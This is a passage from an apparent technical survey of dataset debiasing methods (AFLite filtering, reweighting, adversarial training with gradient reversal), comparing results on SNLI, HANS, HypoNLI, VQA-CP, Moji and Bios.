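AFLite can also find patterns that word counts miss. In WinoGrande, each problem asks which of two people or things a blank refers to. One deleted problem says that a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting. A model can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the object the monkey loved, although no single word reveals the answer. AFLite reduced 47,000 problems to 12,282. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how differently the embeddings were distributed for the two answers, where 0 means no difference. The difference fell from 2.53 to 0.12 with AFLite, to 2.42 with a filter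 based on individual words, and to 2.51 with random deletion. AFLite had an advantage on this measure because it used the same embeddings to choose its deletions.

### Results on SNLI and HANS

Le Bras and colleagues first used artificial data to check that filtering removes a shortcut but leaves the task intact. The two classes formed concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, so the researchers gave 75% of the points extra features that made the classes linearly separable. Before filtering, a linear classifier scored 83.5% on the easiest version of this data and a more flexible model scored 97.0%. After filtering, the linear classifier fell to 50.7%, while the flexible model still scored 90.7%.

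For SNLI, they cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa-large on what was left. The table shows accuracy on the three types of non-entailed pairs in HANS, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a different order, copies a run of consecutive words from it, or copies a complete phrase. Each figure is the average of five runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

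| Training data | Reordered words | Consecutive words | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI (550,000) | 88.4 (2.2) | 28.2 (3.4) | 21.7 (7.1) |
| Random subset (182,000) | 56.6 (14.7) | 19.6 (5.6) | 13.8 (2.9) |
| AFLite subset (182,000) | 94.1 (3.5) | 46.3 (6.0) | 38.5 (15.2) |

Training on the filtered data, which has a third of the examples, gave better results than training on the full data. The 18-point gain on consecutive words is well outside the variation between runs. The 17-point gain on complete phrases is less certain, because the filtered runs varied so much there.

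These figures cover only the half of HANS where the answer is "not entailed", so a model could score higher just by predicting entailment less often. This is plausible here because the filtered data contains many more neutral examples than contradictions, and when Sanh and colleagues debiased BERT, its accuracy on the entailed half of HANS fell by 17 points. Without results for that half, the table can't show how much of the gain comes from telling the two classes apart more accurately.

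Gains elsewhere were smaller. On a set of hand-written diagnostic pairs, filtering raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.7% for logical reasoning but lowered it from 72.6% to 69.9% for pairs that depend on who did what to whom. On stress tests with distracting text and spelling errors, models trained on the filtered and full data scored within 1.5 points of each other. Le Bras and colleagues also tried Adversarial NLI, three rounds of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. After further training on each round, the model first trained on filtered SNLI scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8%, compared with 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% for the one first trained on the full dataset.

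### How redundant the data is

The random subsets help show how much a network's performance drops when it loses most of its training data, which effective sample size does not measure. Trained on a random 92,000 SNLI examples, about a sixth of the total, RoBERTa scored 88.3% in-distribution, compared with 92.6% when trained on the full dataset. BERT scored 87.6%, compared with 91.3%. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the dataset is highly redundant.

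On HANS, however, training on a random third of SNLI lowered accuracy on reordered words by 32 points. Random deletion keeps the proportion of examples that conflict with the overlap shortcut the same but reduces their already small number. Losing them barely affects ordinary test accuracy. The redundancy is therefore mostly among the aligned examples, which fits the earlier result that the effective sample size of balanced data can't exceed four times the number of conflicting examples.

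Random deletion also leaves the shortcut in place. A RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis scored 72.0% on the full data and 70.4% when trained on the random 92,000. With an AFLite subset of the same size, it scored 48.5%. This is still above one third, although unequal label counts may explain part of the gap.

### Where filtering loses to the full dataset

On images, filtering was a better way to shrink the dataset, but it did not improve on training with the full dataset. Le Bras and colleagues kept 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested networks trained on it on ImageNet-A, a set of unusual photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives accuracy for two sizes of the same network design.

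| Training images | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| Random 40% | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| AFLite 40% | 7.2 | 10.4 |

Both networks scored one or two points higher when trained on the filtered images than on the random ones, but they did about twice as well with the full dataset. Le Bras and colleagues point out that the language experiments started from a network pretrained on huge amounts of text, whereas these networks were trained on ImageNet alone. ImageNet also has many classes with uneven numbers of images, so a smaller subset is less likely to cover them all. Filtering therefore seems most promising when a network already has most of the general knowledge it needs from pretraining.

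### Easy examples and disputed labels

An example can be predictable because it contains a shortcut or because it is easy. AFLite deletes both kinds. For instance, it removed a valid entailment pair from SNLI in which the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles".

Human accuracy gives a rough measure of this problem. People agree with the official label on 88.1% of the original SNLI examples. Agreement falls to 82.3% after filtering with embeddings from an older network with fixed word vectors, 80.3% with BERT embeddings and 77.8% with RoBERTa embeddings. Better embeddings let a linear classifier solve more of the genuine task, so AFLite removes more of it. He, Zha and Wang had the same problem with a bias-only model that was too capable.

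The surviving examples are also more likely to have disputed labels. In one retained pair, a player kicks a soccer ball towards the goal, and the hypothesis that a player is passing the ball is labeled a contradiction. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the evaluation data of four datasets using embeddings from 18 different networks. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the surviving examples. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the label is wrong, but filtering training data could also concentrate wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong and filtering keeps all of those examples but only a third of the dataset, 15% of the remaining labels are wrong.

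Phang and colleagues found other problems with filtered test sets. Most networks scored 80% to 90% on the ordinary MultiNLI evaluation data, but none exceeded 45% after the data was filtered with the strongest network. The ranking of the networks changed with the choice of embeddings, and a network did especially badly on data filtered with its own pretrained version. A filtered set thus partly reflects the strengths of the network used to filter it, so scores on it are a poor way to compare models.

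### New artifacts and the limits of balancing

Deleting examples can create new shortcuts, as with the word "no" in SNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues described. AFLite partly protects against this because it retrains its classifiers after every deletion, so it can find patterns that the last round introduced. But it will miss any pattern that a linear classifier can't detect in the embeddings AFLite uses.

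Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the same loop to clean tests instead of training data. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, they look for questions about images and videos that a model can answer without seeing the image or video. They train a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions, score it on the rest, and rotate until every question has a score. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. Training helped partly because the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

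Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions and measured the gap between a video model's scores with and without the video. A wider gap means more of the score depends on seeing the video. The gap was 12.4 points before filtering and between 12.2 and 12.4 after random removal. Automatic filtering with repeated rescoring raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7. Hand-written rules for each type of question, which rely on knowing the shortcuts, raised it further, to 16.7. On MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge questions with few learnable patterns, filtering had no more effect than random removal.

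*WINOGRANDE* and similar benchmarks prompted a broader objection. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* argues that too little balancing leaves shortcuts, while too much removes the signal the task depends on. It leaves open whether any amount in between would avoid both problems. Its example of too little balancing is a sentiment dataset of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, yet a model can memorize the four word pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would fix this. In the XOR task described earlier, however, only the combination of values predicts the label, so balancing the combinations would leave no signal in the data.

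The paper also describes an arms race in which dataset builders filter with stronger models and developers soon train even stronger models that solve the filtered datasets. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a filtered benchmark, rose from 47% to 93%, and on WinoGrande from 79% to 90%. It isn't clear that these gains came from shortcuts, since the later models were also better at language. The argument is strongest against trying to remove every correlation. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that filtering can remove some correlations and improve generalization, which is all that the HANS results require.

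### Deletion as a weight of zero

AFLite is a form of reweighting in which every weight is either 0 or 1. Its predictability score serves the same purpose as $b$, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, and is also computed from held-out predictions. However, AFLite trains its classifiers on a representation of the whole input, whereas most bias-only models use only a suspected shortcut. AFLite therefore assumes that whatever a linear classifier can easily extract from the embeddings is the shortcut. Puli and colleagues proved that a shortcut can't be identified from inputs and labels alone, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

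A hard threshold discards information that a graded weight would use. An example that scores 0.76 may be removed while one that scores 0.74 keeps its full influence. When the remaining examples are weighted equally, the effective sample size is the number kept, which is 33% of SNLI in the HANS experiment. The random subset has the same effective sample size but did far worse, so the choice of examples matters at least as much as their number.

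Deleting examples reduces the compute needed for training, and its effect doesn't fade when a large network fits every example, as the effect of weights can. Deletion also works for people who publish data but don't train the models. Sakaguchi and colleagues note that benchmark creators can't make future developers use a debiasing method, so they have to clean the data itself.

### The adversarial objective and gradient reversal

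Adversarial training for debiasing grew out of work on adapting classifiers to new kinds of data. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted networks trained on one source of images, such as computer-generated ones, to work on another. They trained a second classifier, the discriminator, to predict an image's source from the network's internal representation, and trained the encoder, which produces that representation, to prevent this. The same method can keep a shortcut out of the representation if the discriminator is trained to predict the shortcut instead of the source.

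For the hypothesis-only shortcut in SNLI, the encoder $E$ turns the premise into a list of numbers $u$ and the hypothesis into another list $v$. The main classifier $C$ predicts the label $y$ from both. The discriminator $D$ tries to predict the same label from $v$ alone. If $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the objective is

$$\min_{E,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\; \ell\big(C(u,v),\,y\big) - \lambda\,\ell\big(D(v),\,y\big)$$

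The discriminator maximizes this expression by reducing its own loss. The encoder minimizes it by reducing the main loss and increasing the discriminator's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two objectives.

Gradient reversal lets developers train all three parts together with ordinary software. They insert an extra layer between the encoder and the discriminator. When the network makes predictions, the layer passes $v$ on unchanged. When the training signal travels back, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$. With learning rate $\mu$, each step changes the encoder's parameters $\theta$ to

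$$\theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \ell_C}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell_D}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where $\ell_C$ and $\ell_D$ are the losses of the main classifier and the discriminator. These two update their own parameters in the usual way.

If both were as accurate as possible, their average losses would equal the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing $u$ and $v$, or $v$ alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the encoder would then maximize how much the premise adds to what the hypothesis already reveals about the label. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* derives the same objective by asking the model to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, a task that hypothesis-only cues can't solve. By Bayes' rule,

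$$\log P(\text{premise} \mid y, h) = \log P(y \mid \text{premise}, h) - \log P(y \mid h) + \log P(\text{premise} \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the hypothesis. The last term doesn't depend on the label, and the paper treats it as fixed. The first two are the main classifier and the discriminator. Sharing the encoder is essential, because a separate hypothesis-only model would add a term that the encoder couldn't affect, and training would proceed as if it weren't there.

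The paper tests this on artificial pairs of letters, where the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. In training, every entailed hypothesis also ends in "c". An ordinary network learned to look for the "c" and scored 50% on test examples without it. Strong enough gradient reversal raised accuracy to 100%. The training set has no examples that break the link between "c" and entailment, so no set of weights could have balanced it. The adversarial method succeeds because it adds information missing from the labels, that the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer.

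Hiding the letter "c" does no harm because it has no other use, but hiding a word in a real sentence can remove information the main classifier needs. For example, one SNLI premise describes a man doing tricks on a skateboard, and its hypothesis is "Nobody is doing tricks". If the encoder removes every trace of "nobody", the main classifier can't distinguish this hypothesis from its opposite. Reweighting leaves the word available and only weakens its association with the label.

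### Results for hypothesis-only discriminators

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) applied the method to InferSent, a network that encodes the premise and hypothesis separately. They also tried a variant without a discriminator, which replaces the premise in some training pairs with a random one, keeps the label, and reverses the gradient that reaches the hypothesis encoder. This penalizes the network for predicting the label when the premise is useless. The table gives accuracy.

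| Training | SNLI test | SNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 68.0 |
| Discriminator | 83.6 | 66.3 |
| Random premises | 78.3 | 55.6 |

Both methods lowered accuracy on the hard subset, where a model that ignores hypothesis-only cues should improve. This may be because the hard subset still contains such cues, or because the encoder lost useful information about the hypothesis. Belinkov and colleagues favour the first explanation. In support, they report that one setting of the random-premise method cut predictions of contradiction by about half for hypotheses with give-away words such as "sleeping" and "cat". Two other reported settings, one for each method, had no consistent effect.

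Transfer to other datasets looked somewhat better. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* reports tests of SNLI-trained models on twelve other datasets, including the hard subset. The discriminator improved accuracy on nine of them, by 0.2 to 6.5 points, and lowered accuracy on SNLI by an average of 1.1 points. The researchers chose the settings separately for each target dataset using labelled examples from it, so a developer who doesn't know the target should expect smaller gains. Stronger gradient reversal raised accuracy on SICK by 11 points but lowered it on the hard subset by 4.2.

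Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained up to 20 discriminators at once and averaged their losses. Accuracy on the hard subset rose by a statistically significant 1.6 points with 20 discriminators, and by 1.1 points with one, which could be chance. The average improvement with 20 discriminators over thirteen test sets, including SNLI itself, was 2.5 points, but most of it came from two datasets with gains of 12.2 and 13.5 points. The average gain across the other eleven was about 0.6 points.

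### Why the shortcut can survive in the representation

A shortcut can remain in the encoder's representations even when the discriminator does no better than guessing. Belinkov and colleagues froze the trained encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis representations. The new classifier did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Even with random encoder parameters, a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The pretrained word vectors that feed the encoder already contain the cues, and adversarial training hadn't changed them.

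Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same problem in a network that predicts the sentiment of tweets. The discriminator tried to predict the author's race, a label inferred partly from dialect. Without adversarial training, a classifier could predict race from the network's representation with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After adversarial training, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same design, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that neither had seen. The training had removed only part of the information, although the discriminator's accuracy suggested that it had removed all of it.

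One reason is that the discriminator trains against an encoder that changes at every step, so the encoder only has to move the information somewhere the current discriminator isn't using. A new classifier trains on a fixed encoder and has time to find that information. Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could recover the attribute even from the encoder's own training examples, which ruled out the explanation that the encoder had merely memorized how to hide it in those examples.

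Another reason is that inaccurate predictions can still contain information about the label. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to increase the discriminator's loss, which is highest when the discriminator assigns high probability to the wrong label. If there were two possible labels and the discriminator were wrong on every example, reversing its predictions would recover the label perfectly.

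A discriminator can also be too simple to detect the shortcut. Suppose the encoder stores the shortcut in two numbers, each randomly $+1$ or $-1$, whose product is $+1$ for one label and $-1$ for the other. No linear discriminator can do better than chance, but a small network can read off the label exactly. Stacey and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. After training against ten linear discriminators, a new linear classifier recovered the label from the hypothesis 56% of the time, while a new non-linear one did so 66% of the time, the same as with no adversarial training. Since the main classifier is non-linear, it may still be able to use a shortcut that linear discriminators can't detect.

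Adversarial training works better with more discriminators and with smaller representations. The table shows how accurately the best of 20 new linear classifiers could recover the label from hypothesis representations of two sizes.

| Discriminators in training | 256 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 66% |
| 1 | 44% | 62% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 20 | 44% | 53% |

A stronger adversary can make training fail. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, five discriminators reduced leakage on the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. With $\lambda = 5$, accuracy on sentiment stayed at 50%. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a different debiasing method, reports that an initial attempt at adversarial training was too unstable to be practical.

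### Shortcuts that correlate with the label or involve both inputs

The discriminator can predict the shortcut instead of the label, but this causes a different conflict. Suppose a two-valued shortcut agrees with the label on 80% of the examples, and each label is equally common. The discriminator could then correctly infer the shortcut from a perfect classifier's predictions 80% of the time. Making the predictions independent of the shortcut would limit accuracy on this data to 70%, so the adversarial objective penalizes even a classifier that ignores the shortcut.

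Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, avoid this by also giving the discriminator the correct label as input. The encoder then has to hide only the differences among examples with the same label, which a perfect classifier can do. The discriminator also gets better at detecting the attribute, because the features that reveal it may differ by label. This doesn't work for a hypothesis-only discriminator, because its task is to predict the label.

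Word overlap is a worse fit for adversarial training because it is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis. Neither $u$ nor $v$ contains it alone, so a discriminator given only one of them can't detect it. A discriminator that predicts the label from both would have the same input and target as the main classifier, so the encoder couldn't make the discriminator fail without making the classifier fail too.

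A developer could train the discriminator to predict the amount of overlap from the network's final representation, but it is hard to remove information about overlap without also removing information the task needs. Deciding whether "The actor was paid by the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" requires comparing the same words that make up the overlap. Networks such as BERT also mix information between the two sentences at every layer, so they have no separate hypothesis representation to which a developer could attach a hypothesis-only discriminator. Reweighting avoids these problems because it needs only one number per example, which a simple overlap model can supply whatever the design of the main network.

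## Studies that compare the methods on the same data

Scores from separate papers can't reliably be used to rank the methods, because the networks, test sets and amount of tuning differ. A few studies compare reweighting with data filtering or adversarial training on the same dataset.

### Give-away phrases in HypoNLI

Liu and colleagues built *HypoNLI* around phrases of up to three words, possibly with gaps, that occur in at least 50 training hypotheses. A phrase's strength is the share of hypotheses containing it that have its most common label. In SNLI, 96.4% of the hypotheses containing "in this picture" are entailments, and 93.5% of those containing "at home" are contradictions. The SNLI test set has 327 hard pairs, for which the most common label of every phrase with a strength above 0.8 is wrong, and 1,760 easy pairs, for which it is right. The cut-off is 0.7 for MultiNLI, where phrases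 are weaker.

The main model was InferSent, which Liu and colleagues trained in three ways:

- **Down-sampling** deletes every training example whose hypothesis contains a phrase above a chosen threshold, then deletes more until the labels are equally common.
- **Weighting** multiplies the loss by 5 for every example without such a phrase.
- **Adversarial training** uses gradient reversal against discriminators that predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

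They also combined the adversary with instance weights. When training the discriminators, they gave five times the weight to examples that contain a phrase, which helped the discriminators learn the phrases. They kept the opposite weights for the classifier. In a final version, the weights rose by 0.5 during training whenever accuracy on easy development pairs was at least 15 points higher than on hard ones (10 points for MultiNLI). Otherwise, they fell by 0.5, but never below their starting value. The table gives accuracy, with a threshold of 0.8 for down-sampling.

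| Training | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 | 70.4 | 92.7 | 54.4 |
| Down-sampling | 82.9 | 90.4 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 91.4 | 53.6 |
| Weighting | 84.1 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 54.9 |
| Adversary | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 68.8 | 91.1 | 54.7 |
| Adversary, fixed weights | 82.2 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 87.9 | 55.3 |
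| Adversary, changing weights | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 79.4 | 58.8 |

Of the methods used alone, weighting did best on both hard subsets and reduced overall accuracy the least. But the margins are tiny. One point on the SNLI hard subset is about three pairs, so the model trained with weighting classified about nine more pairs correctly than the model with ordinary training, and the models trained with the other two methods classified three or four more than ordinary training.

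The adversary with changing weights had a much larger effect. It classified about 27 more hard pairs correctly than ordinary training did, but about 334 fewer easy pairs. Its accuracy was lower on the easy pairs than on the whole test set, so it probably removed hypothesis information that the task needs.

How much the adversary contributed is unclear because Liu and colleagues didn't test changing weights without one. Adding an adversary to fixed weights raised accuracy on the SNLI hard subset by 1.6 points, and letting the weights change added another 4.0. The version with changing weights also relied on development pairs sorted into easy and hard, which gave it information about the shortcut that the other versions lacked. A better network helped more than any of the methods, with BERT scoring 71.2% on the hard subset after ordinary training.

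### How the threshold changes the ranking

Liu and colleagues write that they used a threshold of 0.8 in this comparison because it does best on the hard subsets. This is true for ESIM on SNLI, where it raised hard accuracy from 68.2% to 70.9%, but their results for other thresholds show that it isn't true for InferSent. The table gives the share of training examples left and InferSent's accuracy on the hard subsets. The random columns are for randomly chosen training sets of the same size and label proportions.

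| Threshold | SNLI left | Hard | Hard, random | MultiNLI left | Hard | Hard, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 56.0 | 48.7 | 24.4% | 56.1 | 50.9 |
| 0.6 | 19.8% | 58.0 | 54.1 | 53.1% | 59.7 | 53.4 |
| 0.7 | 43.8% | 61.5 | 56.0 | 68.0% | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| 0.8 | 67.4% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 81.2% | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| No deletion | 100% | 58.9 | | 100% | 54.4 | |

On SNLI, a threshold of 0.7 gives a hard score of 61.5%, about the same as weighting, but overall accuracy falls to 80.9%. The adversary with changing weights still does better, with the same overall accuracy and a hard score almost 6 points higher.

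On MultiNLI, down-sampling with a threshold of 0.6 scores 59.7% on the hard subset, higher than every method in the final comparison. It beats the adversary with changing weights by only about three pairs, but it also has higher overall accuracy (67.5% compared with 66.5%) and needs no discriminator. Choosing a threshold by its hard score amounts to tuning on the test set, so 59.7% is somewhat optimistic, though Liu and colleagues also gave the hard score as their reason for choosing 0.8.

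The random deletions separate two effects of down-sampling. On SNLI at a threshold of 0.7, training on fewer examples lowered hard accuracy by 2.9 points, and choosing which ones to delete raised it by 5.5. It takes relatively few examples to learn the phrases. Trained on a random 4% of SNLI, about 22,000 examples, InferSent still scored 93.8% on the easy pairs and 48.7% on the hard ones.

### Weights that ignore the label

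*HypoNLI* weights each sentence pair by whether its hypothesis contains a phrase strongly associated with a label, not by whether that phrase predicts the correct label. Its weights therefore have the same flaw as those in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, and they don't change the ideal prediction for any sentence pair. Weighting probably helps because the network trains more on pairs without such a phrase, where it has to compare the two sentences.

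The study therefore doesn't test the kind of reweighting that balances labels. The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, which takes the label into account, helped InferSent more on a different hard subset of SNLI, but it also lowered overall accuracy much more.

Down-sampling in *HypoNLI* also ignores the label. It deletes every hypothesis that contains a given phrase, which avoids the new shortcuts that Gururangan and colleagues warned about but also removes the training examples that contradict the original shortcut.

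### Changing answers in VQA-CP

Clark and colleagues tested their method on VQA-CP v2, where the typical answers change between training and testing. Their bias-only model received only the question type, one of 65 categories such as "What color is". They compared their results with two scores from earlier papers on adversarial training, in which the discriminator received only the representation of the question.

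One of these scores comes from *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019). Grand and Belinkov trained their main model on 90% of the data. It had the same basic design as Clark and colleagues' model but a different implementation. The two ordinary models scored within 0.4 points of each other, so the gains in the table are reasonably comparable.

| Method | Ordinary | Debiased | Gain | Tuned on the test set |
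|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 39.18 | 40.06 | 0.88 | No |
| Product of experts | 39.18 | 39.93 | 0.75 | No |
| Learned-mixin | 39.18 | 48.69 | 9.51 | No |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 39.18 | 52.05 | 12.87 | Yes |
| Adversary | 38.80 | 42.33 | 3.53 | Yes |

The other adversarial score, 41.17%, is from a 2018 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who also chose their model on the test set. Both adversarial methods therefore beat reweighting, but with an advantage in tuning. The learned-mixin without a penalty did better than either adversarial method without that advantage.

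Reweighting may have had little effect partly because no answer is common enough for the weights to change much. In the first version of the original dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of "What sport is" questions, and weights of $1-b$ would reduce its share of the total weight only to about 30%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the product of experts isn't limited in this way and gained no more than reweighting did.

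The bias-only model also treats all questions of one type alike, although the typical answer fits some of them much better than others. For example, "Is this a black bear?" and "Is this a photo or painting?" have the same type, for which the usual answer is "no". The learned-mixin method uses $g(x)$ to set how much it relies on the bias-only model. This value was 4.65 for the bear question and 0 for the painting question. Across the test data, $g(x)$ had a correlation of 0.77 with the bias-only model's expected accuracy.

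Grand and Belinkov found that the adversary had serious drawbacks. Accuracy on held-out questions with the same answer patterns as the training data fell from 67.8% to 56.9%. The improvement on the test set came almost entirely from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 59.7%. Random guessing would score about 50% on these, so the network could make part of that gain just by no longer following the training data's answer patterns. On open-ended questions, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 40.8%. The debiased networks often ignored important words in the question and relied on whatever was most prominent in the image.

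The adversary was also hard to train. When the adversary was at full strength from the start, the best version scored 36.3%, lower than ordinary training. The adversary helped only when Grand and Belinkov introduced it after 2,000 steps and increased its strength over the next 4,000.

### Tweets and biographies with demographic labels

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) compared all three families of methods on two tasks where the shortcut is a demographic attribute. In the Moji dataset, a classifier decides whether a tweet is happy or sad. Of the 100,000 training tweets, 80% of the happy ones resemble African American English and 80% of the sad ones resemble Standard American English. In the Bios dataset, the classifier assigns a biography to one of 28 professions, and the attribute is gender. The training set has about 257,000 biographies.

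Every example has a demographic label, so the researchers could compute the weights by counting, without a bias-only model. They kept the pretrained text encoders fixed and trained only a small network on top, so the adversary could change the small network's representations but not the encoder's.

The paper measures bias as the gap between groups, such as male and female nurses, in the share of examples that the classifier correctly recognises. It computes this gap for each label and combines the gaps using the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. The table gives averages over five runs, with training time relative to ordinary training. "Several adversaries" means three discriminators trained with a penalty that makes them use different information.

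| Training | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Moji time | Bios accuracy | Bios gap | Bios time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighting | 74.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 74.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| Down-sampling | 71.9 | 23.2 | 0.5 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 81.1 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Several adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 109.4 | 81.1 | 12.6 | 2.4 |
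| Several adversaries, weighting | 74.6 | 18.9 | 108.2 | 74.1 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Several adversaries, down-sampling | 72.2 | 14.3 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 9.9 | 2.3 |

On Moji, weighting did better than down-sampling on both measures. This is consistent with its larger effective sample size, which would be 64,000 tweets, compared with 40,000 for down-sampling. Weighting and a single adversary performed about equally, given that the adversary's gap varied by 3.7 points between runs. Using several adversaries reduced the gap by another 3 points.

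On Bios, the best method depends on how much accuracy a developer is willing to give up. For each point of accuracy lost, the gap fell by about 2.8 points with either adversarial method, 2.2 with down-sampling and 1.1 with weighting. But the adversarial methods removed only about a fifth of the gap, while weighting removed more than half.

Han and colleagues conclude that balancing and the removal of demographic information complement each other. For the adversarial methods, the table supports this in only one of four cases, down-sampling on Moji, where the gap fell to 14.3. The other three combinations did about as well as one of their two components alone.

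Equal proportions may not be the best target. When Han and colleagues weighted the tweets so that aligned examples carried only 40% of the total weight, accuracy was 74.5% and the gap was 11.3, better than with several adversaries. However, they report 40% because it gave the best test results, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

### Why the balancing target matters

The paper's main results list balanced training as one method, in a single row for both datasets. The row's Moji figures match those for weighting and its Bios figures match those for down-sampling, so the two results came from different procedures.

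The two Bios rows in the table above also use different targets. The next table gives accuracy and then the gap for each target.

| Balancing target | Weighting | Down-sampling | Biographies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women | 82.3, 15.6 | 82.1, 15.9 | 237,000 |
| Equal numbers within each profession | 75.7, 13.9 | 79.4, 9.7 | 37,000 |
| Equal size for every profession-gender group | 74.7, 7.4 | 66.1, 10.9 | 5,000 |

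Balancing gender overall has almost no effect, because the dataset is already nearly balanced by gender and the link between gender and profession remains. Down-sampling does better than weighting on both measures with the second target, and worse on both with the third.

The amount of data left explains the result in the third row. Weighting uses all 257,000 biographies, but here only 5,000 are left, or about 90 for each of the 56 profession-gender groups. That is few for training a classifier with 28 labels.

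The second row is harder to explain. If the mix of professions stays unchanged, down-sampling can keep only as many biographies as the most one-sided profession allows. Keeping 37,000 biographies would mean that about 7% of the people in that profession belong to the less common gender. Weighting should be more precise here, but it did worse.

Tuning may partly explain weighting's low accuracy on Bios. For each debiasing method, Han and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest gap among those that kept accuracy above a minimum. They report a minimum of 73.7% for weighting on Bios, and both of its low accuracies are just above that. The chosen learning rate was also a hundredth of the rate for ordinary training, so the weighted network may not have trained for long enough.

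### Training time

Ordinary training took 35 seconds on Moji and 16 minutes on Bios. By the ratios in the table, training with one adversary would take about 21 minutes on either dataset, and training with several would take more than an hour on Moji. Adversarial training adds so much time on Moji because Han and colleagues trained the adversary for 60 passes over the data for every pass by the main model. Down-sampling took about 5 minutes on Bios because it left so little data.

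These figures favour weighting more than figures from many other projects would, because counting demographic labels takes almost no time, while correcting for a natural shortcut usually requires a bias-only model. Training ten held-out BERT models, each on nine tenths of the data, could take about as much compute as nine ordinary BERT runs. The table also leaves out the work of tuning the number, size and strength of the adversaries.

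### What better tuning changed

Han and colleagues acknowledge that some of their baselines, including the method with several adversaries, do better with more tuning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Han, Baldwin and Cohn, repeated the comparison in *fairlib*, a software library for debiasing experiments, with a more systematic search for good settings. The table gives averages over five runs. Adaptive sampling draws examples from each group with probabilities that change during training according to the groups' losses, so on average it acts like reweighting with weights that change.

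| Training | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Bios accuracy | Bios gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.3 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 14.9 |
| Balanced training | 75.4 | 12.3 | 83.8 | 9.5 |
| Adaptive sampling | 75.1 | 9.5 | 82.2 | 10.5 |
| One adversary | 75.6 | 10.7 | 81.7 | 9.3 |
| Several adversaries | 75.6 | 9.6 | 81.9 | 9.4 |

Even the ordinary Moji model has a different gap than in the earlier study, so the gaps are comparable only within each study. On Moji, all the debiasing methods have about the same accuracy, and the adversaries have slightly smaller gaps than balanced training. On Bios, balanced training and the adversaries have almost the same gap, but balanced training is about 2 points more accurate. It is also the only method that Shen and colleagues found to improve both accuracy and fairness on Bios. The earlier study reported that balanced training lost 2.9 points of accuracy. The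 later comparison has only one row for balanced training, so it doesn't show whether weighting or down-sampling is better.

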